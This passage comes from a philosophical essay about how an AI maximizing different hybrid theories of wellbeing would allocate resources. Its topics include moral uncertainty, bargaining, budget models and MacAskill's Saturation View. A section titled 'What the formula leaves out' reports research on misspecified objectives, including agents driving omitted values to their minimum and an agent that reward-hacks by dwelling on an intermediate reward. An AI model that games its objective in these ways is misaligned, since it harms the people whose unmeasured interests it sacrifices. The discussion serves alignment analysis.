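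Now take a designer who is 75% confident in hedonism and 25% confident in a theory that lists pleasure and knowledge. Let P be the pleasure in a life and K the knowledge, in units that the list theory counts equally. Both theories count P, and only the list theory counts K, so her score for a life is

0.75P + 0.25(P + K) = P + 0.25K.

A pluralist such as Hooker could hold that a unit of knowledge does a person a quarter as much good as a unit of pleasure. His formula would also be P + 0.25K, so a machine would make the same choices with his formula as with the designer's. But the two would disagree about a trade in which someone loses one unit of pleasure and gains four of knowledge. The pluralist is certain that the trade leaves the person exactly as well off as before, while the designer is certain that it doesn't. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the person is worse off by one unit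 and a 25% chance that they are better off by three, so the expected change is zero.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads like suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods like happiness. Someone can likewise accept this without believing that any pain is four times as bad as a matching pleasure is good. Suffering matters more than happiness on some plausible views and equally on others, and MacAskill and colleagues think it matters less on no reasonable view. Averaging over the plausible views therefore gives suffering extra weight.

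MacAskill and colleagues make a similar argument for objective goods. Some theories imply that knowledge and beauty benefit people in themselves and others that they don't, but none implies that having them makes a life worse in itself. Anyone unsure which theory is right therefore has a reason to promote these goods. That reason is decisive if promoting them takes nothing away from other goods, as on Bob's route home. But a machine with limited resources that promotes knowledge has less left for something else, which may be bliss. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about vegetarianism, which others had defended as the choice without moral risk. Restricting your diet takes time and money that could have gone towards saving lives.

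### Letting the theories bargain

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop a method in which a person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. If she is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident in an objective list, a parliament of 100 has sixty hedonists and forty list theorists. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals before they vote. The method doesn't add up scores from different theories. Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and later called it a kind of metaphor that was roughly right but not literally correct (Bostrom 2009).

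If the majority always won, the hedonists, with 60% of the votes, would have no reason to make deals. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose the hedonists want a future of happiness machines and the list theorists want long lives of friendship and understanding, and each future is worth 1 to its supporters and nothing to the other side. If all the delegates vote for their favourite, the hedonists can expect 0.6 and the list theorists 0.4. Both sides would do better with a compromise worth 0.8 to each, so they agree to it. A real lottery might choose an option that hardly anyone supports, so Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume they never discover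 this, as real politicians eventually would.

Each delegate judges the options only by her own theory, so nobody has to compare a unit of pleasure on one theory with a unit of friendship on another. A theory on which every decision is enormously important gets no extra influence, since its number of delegates depends only on its probability.

Newberry and Ord also think a parliament is better at finding compromises than weighting is. If one future scores 10 on hedonism and 1 on the objective list, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both, weighting never chooses the compromise. At equal weights the compromise gets 5 and the others get 5.5, and any other weights raise one of the others further. Newberry and Ord find it intuitive that middle options would be more appropriate than options that are barely acceptable on one theory. But their delegates might not choose the compromise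 either. If the delegates value a fair lottery between the extremes at its average, both sides expect 5.5 from a vote and will turn down a certain 5.

The result depends on what happens if the delegates can't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply bargaining theory, the study of what agreements parties reach or ought to reach, to the parliament. One well-known rule, proposed by John Nash, selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is what the agreement gives it minus what it would get if the talks failed. If failure gives each side 1, and the delegates must choose one of the three futures, the compromise wins with a product of 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 0 for each extreme. If failure means a lottery worth 5.5 to each side, neither side gains from the compromise. A designer who uses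 bargaining to avoid comparing scores still has to choose what happens if the talks fail.

Voting can also produce cycles. Suppose the three pure theories are equally likely, and hedonism ranks three futures A, B, C, while desire theory ranks them B, C, A and the list theory ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, because a person who makes decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series she could have made. The problem disappears if the delegates make all the decisions at once. A person can't realistically plan her life that way, but a machine that chooses among whole futures comes closer to doing so.

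### Giving each theory a share of the resources

A designer could also skip the bargaining and give each theory a budget in proportion to its probability, which avoids having to compare scores between theories or predict a vote. With 60% probability on hedonism and 40% on an objective list theory, the AI would spend 60% of its resources on blissful minds and 40% on lives of friendship and understanding. If the value of each future grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the result would be at least 60% as good by hedonism's standard as spending everything on blissful minds, and at least 40% as good by the list theory's standard as spending everything on friendship and understanding.

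Splitting resources among the theories guarantees each one something, but it may not be enough to pass the outcome test. Suppose keeping "much" of the achievable value means keeping at least half. If three equally probable theories each get a third of the resources, all three will fall short unless what is spent on one also produces value according to the others. Splitting can also be wasteful. If Rebecca spent half her years on cocktails and half on contemplation, she would get about half the available value on each theory, whereas the middle path would give her nearly all of it.

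Budget holders who care about different things can all gain by pooling resources for goods that more of them value, rather than spending them on goods that only one of them values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* uses the word "consensium" for something that everyone values whether or not they contributed to it. For hedonists and list theorists, minds that are both blissful and knowledgeable would be an example, provided that they don't take too many resources to make.

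### A future with two populations

Suppose a machine spends half its resources on blissful minds that know nothing and half on joyless minds that know a great deal. All these minds want only for a red button to be pressed, and the machine has pressed it.

Suppose half of a future's resources go to blissful minds that have nothing good to enjoy, and half go to minds that have knowledge but neither enjoy nor want it. A hedonist thinks this future has half the value of the best one, because only half the resources go to bliss. A theorist whose list contains only knowledge also gives it half, because of the knowledgeable minds. A desire theorist has no objection to it. All three prefer it to a future with no minds. The strict joint requirement gives it zero value, because neither group both enjoys and wants something good.

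Someone who is evenly split between hedonism and the knowledge theory, and who divides resources by probability, would create one population with only bliss and another with only knowledge. Someone who instead weights each theory's value by its probability would find this future as good as one of bliss alone or knowledge alone, although at 51% to 49% she would put everything into the population favored by the more probable theory. At even odds, both would accept a future that is worthless to someone who thinks wellbeing requires bliss and knowledge together.

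They also disagree about how the individual minds are doing. The joint theorist is certain that none of them has any wellbeing. A pluralist who counts pleasure and knowledge equally thinks they are all moderately well off, since each has one of the two goods. The hedger thinks half have excellent lives and the other half have worthless ones, but doesn't know which half is which.

The difference affects what a machine should do if it can also make minds with both goods. The table assumes that a blissful mind and a knowledgeable mind take the same resources to make, and that a mind with both takes either 1.5 or 3 times as much. Each score is a future's value on a theory, as a fraction of the value of the best future available on that theory. The equal weighting averages the scores on hedonism and the knowledge theory.

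| Future | Hedonism | Knowledge theory | Equal weighting | Joint requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only blissful minds | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half blissful, half knowledgeable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Minds with both, at 1.5 times the cost | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Minds with both, at 3 times the cost | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |

The hedger wants a mind with both goods only if it takes fewer resources than two minds with one good each. If wellbeing requires both goods, such a mind is worth making whatever resources it takes. An amplifying hybrid falls between these views. On the previous section's toy theory, with the amounts used there, a mind that delights in what it knows scores eight times as much as one with only the delight or only the knowledge, so it is worth making if it takes fewer resources than eight of those minds.

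### Choosing the probabilities

A hedger has to say how likely each theory is, though not which one is true. MacAskill and colleagues mostly set aside the question of what probabilities people should have, and they leave open whether a person should use her actual probabilities or the ones her evidence supports. When a person makes a decision about her own life, it is clear whose uncertainty matters. But a machine that acts for everyone could use its designers' probabilities, an average of philosophers' opinions, or something else, and these could differ greatly.

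Assigning equal probabilities can still favor some theories, because the probabilities depend on the list of candidates. With three pure theories, hedonism gets a third, but it gets half if the designer counts Bentham's and Mill's versions separately.

The list of candidate theories also affects whether the machine combines goods. A hedge over the pure theories alone gives every hybrid zero probability, which is a strong claim for a designer who is unsure. Suppose she gives 40% to hedonism, 40% to the knowledge theory and 20% to the joint requirement. Using the fractions in the table, the future with two populations scores 0.4. A future of minds with both goods, each needing c times the resources of a simple mind, scores 0.8/c + 0.2, which is higher whenever c is below 4. If she split her credence equally between the two pure theories, combining the goods would score higher only when c is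 below 2.

### Putting the theories on one scale

Adding scores from different theories requires a common unit, though the outcome test does not. In the formula P + 0.25K, both theories counted pleasure, so it was natural to assume that they valued it equally. MacAskill and colleagues defend this kind of comparison using two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count. The obvious way to compare them is to assume that a human life has the same value on both.

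Some theories share nothing that could serve as a unit. In 1989, James Hudson gave pleasure and self-realization as examples of values that obviously can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues answer that Rebecca's choice shows we have intuitions about how to compare them, at least in extreme cases. But the fact that one cocktail is a small loss isn't enough for a machine to work out how many cocktails a morning of contemplation is worth.

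A designer might count an ordinary good human life as 1 on both hedonism and the objective list, since the theories roughly agree about it. Suppose the machine can use some resources to make either bliss worth 1,000 on hedonism and nothing on the list, or rich lives worth 10 on both. If she is 10% confident in hedonism and 90% confident in the list, the bliss has an expected value of 100 and the rich lives have an expected value of 10. The machine makes the bliss, although she is 90% sure that it is worthless. She could instead count the best feasible future as 1 on each theory. If the bliss is the best feasible future on hedonism and the rich lives are the best on the list, the bliss has an expected value of 0.1 and the rich lives about 0.9. The choice of scale reverses the decision, even though her probabilities are the same.

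Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is a mistake to set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every theory and then average. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If value on some theory is proportional to the resources used, its best feasible future turned out to be over a billion times better than expected. On this scale, anyone who learned this would have to give the theory less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between options whose effects hadn't changed. Similarly, if engineers found a way to make bliss ten times as intense as anyone had thought possible, the best feasible future on hedonism might become ten times better, and every existing pleasure would then count for a tenth as much against friendship.

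For theories that have no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues want a scale that gives equally probable theories "equal say". Ted Lockhart had proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives the wrong answer for Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. On Lockhart's scale, a lie is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer even to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues instead rescale the theories so that each has the same standard deviation, which measures how far a theory's scores for the options typically fall from their average.

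Rescaling the theories' scores requires a list of options and a view about how much each one counts. Suppose the list contains thousands of futures that differ only in how blissful their minds are, and a few that differ in how much their minds know. Hedonism's scores will then vary widely, while a theory that values only knowledge will give nearly every future the same score. Changing the mixture of futures on the list changes the rescaling and can therefore change what the AI chooses.

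Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the way theories are put on a common scale. They consider three equally probable views that disagree about whether there are limits to how good or bad a future can be. They compare a cautious option, which has a 90% chance of an abundant and happy world confined to our solar system, with a gamble that has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They keep all the probabilities fixed and compare the views in three ways. If they assume that every view agrees about the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future, the cautious option is much better, and the gamble is far worse than certain extinction. If they equalize the spread of each view's scores, the options come out close together, with the cautious one slightly ahead. If they compare the views two at a time,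 using things that each pair agrees about, the gamble is far better.

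## What a maximizer would do with each formula

Suppose the designers have chosen a formula, out of conviction or as a hedge, and built a machine that maximizes it. The machine's output depends on the formula and on the resources each ingredient of wellbeing requires. We can work out the result for each of the main formulas using a small model with invented numbers.

The machine has 100 units of resources to spend on one life. A unit of pleasure (P) takes 1 unit of resources and a unit of objective goods (G) takes 4, so the machine can choose any combination for which

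P + 4G = 100.

In the model, the maximizer can produce at most 100 units of pleasure or 25 units of goods. Goods take more resources because understanding and friendship presumably need a mind that can reason and remember, while pleasure may not. The model leaves out desire theory because a designer can make a mind want whatever it is going to get.

### Splitting a fixed budget

A pluralist's formula is a sum, P + wG, in which the weight w is the number of units of pleasure that one unit of goods is worth. A unit of resources adds 1 to the score if the machine uses it for pleasure and w/4 if it uses it for goods. If w is below 4, pleasure always adds more, so the machine makes 100 units of pleasure and no goods. If w is above 4, it makes 25 units of goods and no pleasure. The pluralist believes that both benefit people, but changing w from 3.9 to 4.1 switches her machine from making only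 pleasure to making only goods.

If the formula is a product, P^a × G^(1−a), raising pleasure by 1% raises the score by about a%, and raising goods by 1% raises it by about (1 − a)%. The machine therefore does best when it spends a fraction a of its resources on pleasure and the rest on goods. With equal exponents, it spends 50 units on each, which gives P = 50 and G = 12.5. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, it makes 80 units of pleasure and 5 of goods. These fractions don't depend on how many resources a unit of pleasure or goods takes. If a unit of goods took 400 units of resources, the machine with equal exponents would still spend half its resources on goods and get an eighth of a unit.

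If the score is the smaller of P and G, any excess of one over the other adds nothing to the score, so the machine makes them equal at 20 each. This takes 20 units of resources for pleasure and 80 for goods. The result depends on the units of measurement. If the designers counted goods in units half as large, the machine would make about 33 units of pleasure and 17 of the original units of goods.

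The formula for an amplifying hybrid is P + G + kPG, where k sets how much pleasure and goods strengthen each other. Replacing P with 100 − 4G turns the score into

100 + (100k − 3)G − 4kG².

Adding a little of G raises this only if 100k is more than 3, so when k is below 0.03 the machine produces only pleasure. Above that, the best amount of goods is (100k − 3)/(8k). At k = 0.1 this is 8.75, which leaves 65 units of pleasure. At k = 2, as in the earlier toy theory, the machine uses nearly half its resources on goods, and it never uses more than half, however large k is. The threshold also depends on the budget. With 1,000 units of resources it falls to 0.003, so a machine with more resources might provide goods where one with fewer resources and the same formula would provide only pleasure.

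The table gives each result as a share of the best possible result according to a hedonist, who counts only P, and according to a list theorist, who counts only G.

| Formula | P | G | Hedonist's share | List theorist's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w below 4 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Sum, w above 4 | 0 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| Product, equal exponents | 50 | 12.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Product, exponents 0.8 and 0.2 | 80 | 5 | 80% | 20% |
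| Smaller of the two | 20 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Amplifying, k below 0.03 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Amplifying, k = 0.1 | 65 | 8.75 | 65% | 35% |

The two shares total 100% in every row because the hedonist's share is the fraction of the budget that the machine spends on pleasure, and the list theorist's is the fraction it spends on goods. A formula can therefore shift the loss between them but can't reduce the total. If passing the outcome test means keeping at least half of the achievable value on both theories, only the product with equal exponents passes, with exactly half on each.

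Mixed results don't require a hybrid either. On Hurka's balancing view, a pluralist might score a life as √P + √G. The machine would then make 80 units of pleasure and 5 of goods, the same amounts as with the product with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. The result isn't all-or-nothing because each further unit of the same thing adds less to the score.

The list theorist loses less from the even split if pleasure is on her list. Suppose she scores a life as P + 10G, and her best possible life scores 250. The even split scores 175, which is 70% of her best, while the hedonist still gets 50%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because the pleasure the machine produces for the hedonist also counts for her.

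### When one activity provides both

The total can also rise above 100% if a single activity produces pleasure and goods with fewer resources than the machine would need to produce them separately. Suppose a mind can do a kind of study it enjoys, which uses 5 units of resources and yields 4 units of pleasure and 1 of goods. These would take 8 units of resources to produce separately. If the machine spends its whole budget on this study, it makes 80 units of pleasure and 20 of goods, and both theorists keep 80% of what they could have had.

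Delighted study then scores highest under the plain sum for any w between 1 and 16, under both products, and under the amplifying formula for any k above zero. The exception is the formula that takes the smaller of pleasure and goods. A machine maximizing it mixes study with producing only goods until it has about 23.5 units of each, giving up 56 units of pleasure to gain 3.5 of goods.

Human life offers many such activities, but it is much less clear whether a machine that designs minds would find any. A mind that can follow a proof may need little extra to enjoy it. But a joint activity passes the outcome test only if it produces at least half as much pleasure and half as many goods as the most efficient ways of producing each. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a few uses of resources probably achieve far more value per unit than almost any others. They mention a preliminary survey in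 which more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, though, an arrangement of matter that is nearly the best for pleasure is unlikely to be nearly the best for friendship as well.

### The cheapest good that qualifies

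The products above combine the amounts of pleasure and goods in a life. A joint requirement like Kagan's also requires the person to take pleasure in the good thing itself. Suppose that a thing either counts as good or doesn't, and that a person benefits from a good thing in proportion to how much she enjoys it. A maximizer will then look for the good thing that takes the fewest resources to provide. If knowing any truth counts as good, it might spend 0.04 of its 100 units of resources teaching a mind that 91 is not a prime number, and the other 99.96 making the mind ecstatic about it.

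The result is hardly different from the happiness machines. The hedonist keeps 99.96% of the best possible future and the list theorist keeps 0.04%.

Grading goods by their degree of worth helps. Suppose a life's score is the amount of delight multiplied by the worth of its object, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares three objects of delight, with invented figures for the resources needed to provide each.

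| Object of delight | Resources to provide it | Worth | Left for delight | Delight × worth | Delight squared × worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That 91 is not prime | 0.04 | 0.01 | 99.96 | 1 | 100 |
| A good theorem | 10 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 4,050 |
| A deep theory | 40 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |

With simple multiplication, the machine teaches the deep theory. With delight squared, the adjustment that made the Madonna concert the better choice for Heathwood's friend, it teaches the good theorem instead. The designers' grades matter as much as the formula. If they graded a trivial truth at 0.7 of the worth of a deep theory, delight in it would score about 70 under simple multiplication, and the machine would teach the trivial truth.

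Grading also gives the machine no reason to provide more than one great thing. With 1,000 units of resources, it would use 40 on the deep theory and 960 on delight in it. A second theory would take another 40 and add nothing, since the delight it attracted would count just as much if directed at the first. The designers could avoid this by making each further unit of delight in the same thing add less. If the score for each thing is its worth times the square root of the delight in it, and the machine can draw on many equally deep theories, it would teach twelve or thirteen of them, using about half its resources to do so. The result is then much better by the list theorist's standards, but only because the designers added diminishing returns, which aren't part of the joint requirement.

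### What the formula leaves out

The formulas so far have included everything that anyone in the model cared about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave an early formal treatment of objectives that leave something out. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that if the world settles into a final state under the machine's influence, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

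Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they put only the first two into the objective because these are easier to measure. The combined value of all four rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two the designers choose.

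In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimizing an objective that omits an attribute makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold: the omitted attribute can fall far enough, and changing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one reason the second condition might hold. They describe two remedies. One is to keep the omitted attributes as they are, and the other is to let people keep revising the objective, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can react. A welfare maximizer that chooses once among whole futures has neither safeguard.

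A hybrid formula at least includes more than hedonism does. But if people also benefit from being free to run their own lives, a machine that maximizes only pleasure and knowledge has no reason to leave them free when freedom uses resources. Later work suggests that including an attribute isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent with accurate data on how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. For some trade-offs between the two, the agent's best choice is to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The plain sum in the budget model fails in the same way.

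The opposite mistake is to include something that doesn't belong. If hedonism is true, understanding matters only as a means to pleasure, but a hybrid formula rewards it directly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can earn a large reward, M, by reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. The designers mistakenly attach a reward of M/20 to a step on the way. The agent does best by staying at that step forever, because a steady M/20 gives a higher average than a rare M. Similarly, a machine that gave knowledge a small weight of its own might keep accumulating knowledge that no one would ever enjoy.

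Maximizing an inaccurate objective doesn't always end badly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases in which pushing a measure to its extreme ruins the goal from cases in which the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimizing a measure remains useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the measure's errors, and can become harmful if they are more common in the errors. A hybrid formula is probably safest among ordinary human lives, where its errors are modest, but it may be enormously wrong when an AI can make a mind ecstatic about the number 91.

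Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more pessimistic result for machines that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes. They estimate that, to make such an objective safe, designers would need to supply roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the machine needs in case some are unattainable. For a software agent that maintains code, they think this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. They also prove that a limited machine with a modest amount of information can do better than no machine at all, so they attribute the danger to the combination of a rough objective and great competence.

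The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good others are, or nothing about outcomes outside the same cluster. A theory of wellbeing is an attempt to show that this assumption is false. If a short formula correctly described wellbeing, a designer could state it in a line and it would cover every outcome. The result is therefore most worrying for people who think wellbeing is too complicated for any formula, and they have the least reason to give a powerful machine a formula.

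### Value as a product of factors

How much an omission matters depends on how the parts of a future's true value combine. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this value may come from multiplying fairly independent factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. They compare this to a person who has everything going well except for chronic pain or severe depression. She is one problem away from the best kind of life available today, but her wellbeing may be closer to average.

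In the essay's toy model, a future's score is the product of five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future scores (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. The essay calls the future at 0.48 the best feasible one, but elsewhere it defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, which would score about 0.64 in this model. By either definition, the average future has only about 5% to 7% of the value of the best feasible one, and fewer than one future in fifty reaches half the best feasible value.

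The average score depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five always rose and fell together, the average would be one sixth, about 0.17. Societies that do well on one factor often do well on others, so the true average may lie between that figure and the one for independent factors.

The model describes futures that nobody steers, whereas a maximizer would push every factor in its formula as high as it could. This becomes a problem if its designers left a factor out. If the true value is a sum of five equally important factors, leaving one out loses at most a fifth of the possible value. If the true value is a product and the machine drives the missing factor to zero to raise the others, the future is worth nothing. Designers who believe a strict hybrid theory, on which wellbeing requires several things at once, therefore have more reason to worry about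 an incomplete formula than designers who believe in a list of separate goods.

### Copies of one best life

Each formula for pleasure and goods scores a single life. To rank futures, the machine also needs a rule for combining lives, and the simplest is to add up their scores. With that rule, it will find the life with the highest score per unit of resources and make as many copies as it can. If the formula is the product with equal exponents, a machine with a million units of resources could make 10,000 lives, each with 50 units of pleasure and 12.5 of goods.

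The formula affects how large the copied lives are. With that product, two lives with budgets of 50 together score the same as one with a budget of 100, so the machine has no reason to prefer either. The amplifying formula favours large lives. At k = 0.1, one life with a budget of 100 scores about 131, and two lives with budgets of 50 score 105 in total. A machine using this formula would put its resources into fewer and fewer minds, all still identical, until it reached some limit on how much pleasure and understanding one mind can hold.

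Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, calls this the monoculture problem. It compares two worlds with equally many people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply the opposite. The first is that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Raising everyone in Variety to the welfare level of the best-off person, without otherwise changing who they are, would therefore be an improvement. The second is that only the number of people at each welfare level matters. The improved world has the same number at each level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is better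 than Variety.

This argument doesn't depend on what welfare is. A hedonist, a list theorist and a hybrid theorist would put different lives into Homogeneity, but all of them would have to prefer it if they accept the two principles. On a hybrid theory, a good life needs several ingredients, but a copy of that life has the same ingredients as the original.

Some objective goods might make copying harder. In a comment on MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a reader points out that a relationship with your own clone may be worth less than one with somebody different. If relationships are part of wellbeing, the machine would have to make whole communities instead of copying one happy person. At a large enough scale it could still find a community worth copying, so including friendship in a hybrid theory changes what the machine copies without giving it a reason to stop.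 The reader finds this much less troubling than copying one person, and thinks that endless copies of an improved Earth are not obviously worse than a more varied universe.

### The Saturation View

MacAskill proposes changing the rule for combining lives. He imagines all possible kinds of experience laid out as a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, more strongly the higher its welfare. As a spot gets brighter, further experiences there add less light, and its brightness approaches a limit but never reaches it. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

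In a simplified version of the theory, the landscape is a grid of nine cells. A good experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and the adjacent ones, and a cell with x units of welfare has a brightness of x/(x + 1). Copies of a single kind of life can reach at most six cells, so a world of copies is worth less than 6 however many there are, while a varied world can approach 9. MacAskill thinks the real landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, in which case a world of copies would achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value.

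Suppose a maximizer's resources can produce either 10 units of welfare of kind A or 9 of kind B, and the two kinds are far apart in the landscape. Under the same brightness rule, and assuming each kind lights only its own cell, spending everything on A gives 10/11, or about 0.91, while spending half on each gives 5/6 + 4.5/5.5, or about 1.65. The maximizer therefore makes both, even though B is less efficient. With a hundredth of the resources, spending everything on A would be very slightly better. MacAskill intends something similar in the full theory, which behaves almost like simple addition until a world contains a great many near-duplicates.

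The rule can be added to almost any theory of wellbeing. It would give the machine less reason to make minds ecstatic about a single trivial truth, since it would soon gain more from other kinds of delight. But there are countless trivial truths, and if delight in each one counted as a different kind of experience, the machine could still gain a lot from trivial delights. MacAskill would rule this out by counting only "variety worth having", so someone has to judge which differences matter. The rule also fits some hybrids better than others. He prefers to apply it to experiences and other episodes rather than to whole lives, because applying it to lives would favour benefiting people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones. A joint requirement can be applied to each episode separately, but Hurka's balancing view depends on how much pleasure and knowledge a person has over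 her whole life.

A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure will see variety as a loss. The loss is small if the other kinds of mind are nearly as efficient as the best one, as in the example of A and B, where an even split keeps 95% of the possible total. If the second kind produced only a tenth as much welfare as the first, an even split would keep 55%. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than the rest, and if they are right, larger losses are more likely.

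Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replies that the claim that Variety is better is about the pattern of value in the world, not about benefits to anyone in it. He adds that people make similar choices within their own lives. Someone offered an extremely long life might prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetitions of the best one, even if she could never get bored, and she wouldn't think she had wronged her later self by choosing a slightly less good experience. This is the best argument for the view, but it depends on treating separate people like the parts of one life. Someone who chooses variety for herself gets to live a varied life, while each person in Variety gets only one of the different lives and may know nothing of the others. MacAskill accepts that the view won't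 move people who think Homogeneity is best.

Suffering poses a more serious problem for a machine. If bad experiences also saturate, then once a world contains enough suffering of some kind, more of the same kind hardly matters. The machine could improve its score by adding a vast amount of similar suffering along with one life that is barely worth living. If bad experiences don't saturate, a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks the alternatives have equally bad implications.

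Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole project. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which Mill called experiments in living, and that no theorist can know the answers in advance. It adds that MacAskill draws the landscape to fit his own intuitions, so the calculation agrees with them. MacAskill largely concedes this when he describes types and distances as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". But the argument from discovery gives a machine a reason to keep people different only while there is something left to learn. Still, if nobody can work out in advance which lives are worth living, that counts against giving a machine any of these formulas to maximize, including the ones that value variety.

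## Whether choosing the weights is choosing a theory

In the budget model, moving one weight from 3.9 to 4.1 switched the machine from making only pleasure to making only goods. Whoever picked that weight decided what kind of life the machine would create, just as they would have by choosing between pure theories. A sceptic can argue from this that people who use a hybrid still have to choose a theory.

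To score outcomes, designers have to list the factors that count, choose units for measuring them, and settle on a formula and its weights. Together, these choices rank all outcomes by wellbeing. According to the argument, this complete ranking is itself a theory of wellbeing, because it answers every question about whether one life would be better for someone than another. Designers who adopt a hybrid would therefore commit themselves as fully as designers who adopt hedonism.

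Suppose a life's score is aP + bG, where P is pleasure and G is objective goods. A hedonist sets b to 0, and a theorist who counts only objective goods sets a to 0. A pluralist who sets a to 1 and b to 4 is choosing different values for the same two weights. Leaving the weights out amounts to setting both to 1.

If anything, the sceptic's list of decisions is too short, because a welfare-maximizing AI also needs answers about what makes a life go badly and whether the theory covers children and animals. Woodard points out that two theories can share their factors and formula and still disagree on these questions.

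The claim that a complete ranking is a theory needs qualifying, because two people can rank every outcome alike for different reasons. The designer who was 75% confident in hedonism used the same formula as a pluralist, but her weights reflected her probabilities rather than a belief in pluralism. The machine behaves the same way in either case, though, so the sceptic can say that a ranking guides it just as a theory would, even if nobody believes the matching theory.

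Joint-requirement hybrids also combine less than their name suggests. Woodard describes them as "typically special forms of monism", the view that only one kind of thing benefits people. For a hedonist that thing is pleasure, and for Kagan it is pleasure in something good. His theory sets two conditions for a single benefit, which replaces the benefits counted by the hedonist and the list theorist. Most of what each of them counted is worth nothing on Kagan's theory.

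### Two hybrids and one concert

The example of the friend who loves Madonna and mildly likes Miles Davis comes from Heathwood's *Welfare* (2010). He uses it to argue that a hybrid may keep some of the paternalism of an objective list, since it can imply that the concert she would enjoy less would benefit her more. With the numbers used earlier, multiplying enjoyment by worth makes the Davis concert better for her, but squaring enjoyment first makes the Madonna concert better.

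Both formulas satisfy the joint requirement, and they differ only in the exponent on enjoyment. The Davis concert is better for her if the exponent is below a threshold of about 1.46, and the Madonna concert is better if it is above that. A hedonist would choose Madonna, and someone who cared only about the worth of the music would choose Davis, so on this question each hybrid gives the same answer as one of the theories it was supposed to reconcile. Setting the exponent exactly at the threshold implies that the two concerts would be equally good for her, which the hedonist and the list theorist both deny.

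Heathwood thinks hybrids inherit two further problems from objective lists. A theorist still has to explain why some things qualify and others don't, and to compare the things that do. A complete theory might imply that the knowledge someone gets from a newspaper article is worth as much to her as the freedom she gains each day from a higher speed limit. Some philosophers doubt there is any fact about such comparisons. Requiring both enjoyment and an objective good doesn't avoid them, because the benefit of enjoying an article depends on how good the knowledge in it is compared with everything else she could enjoy.

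### Units and zeros

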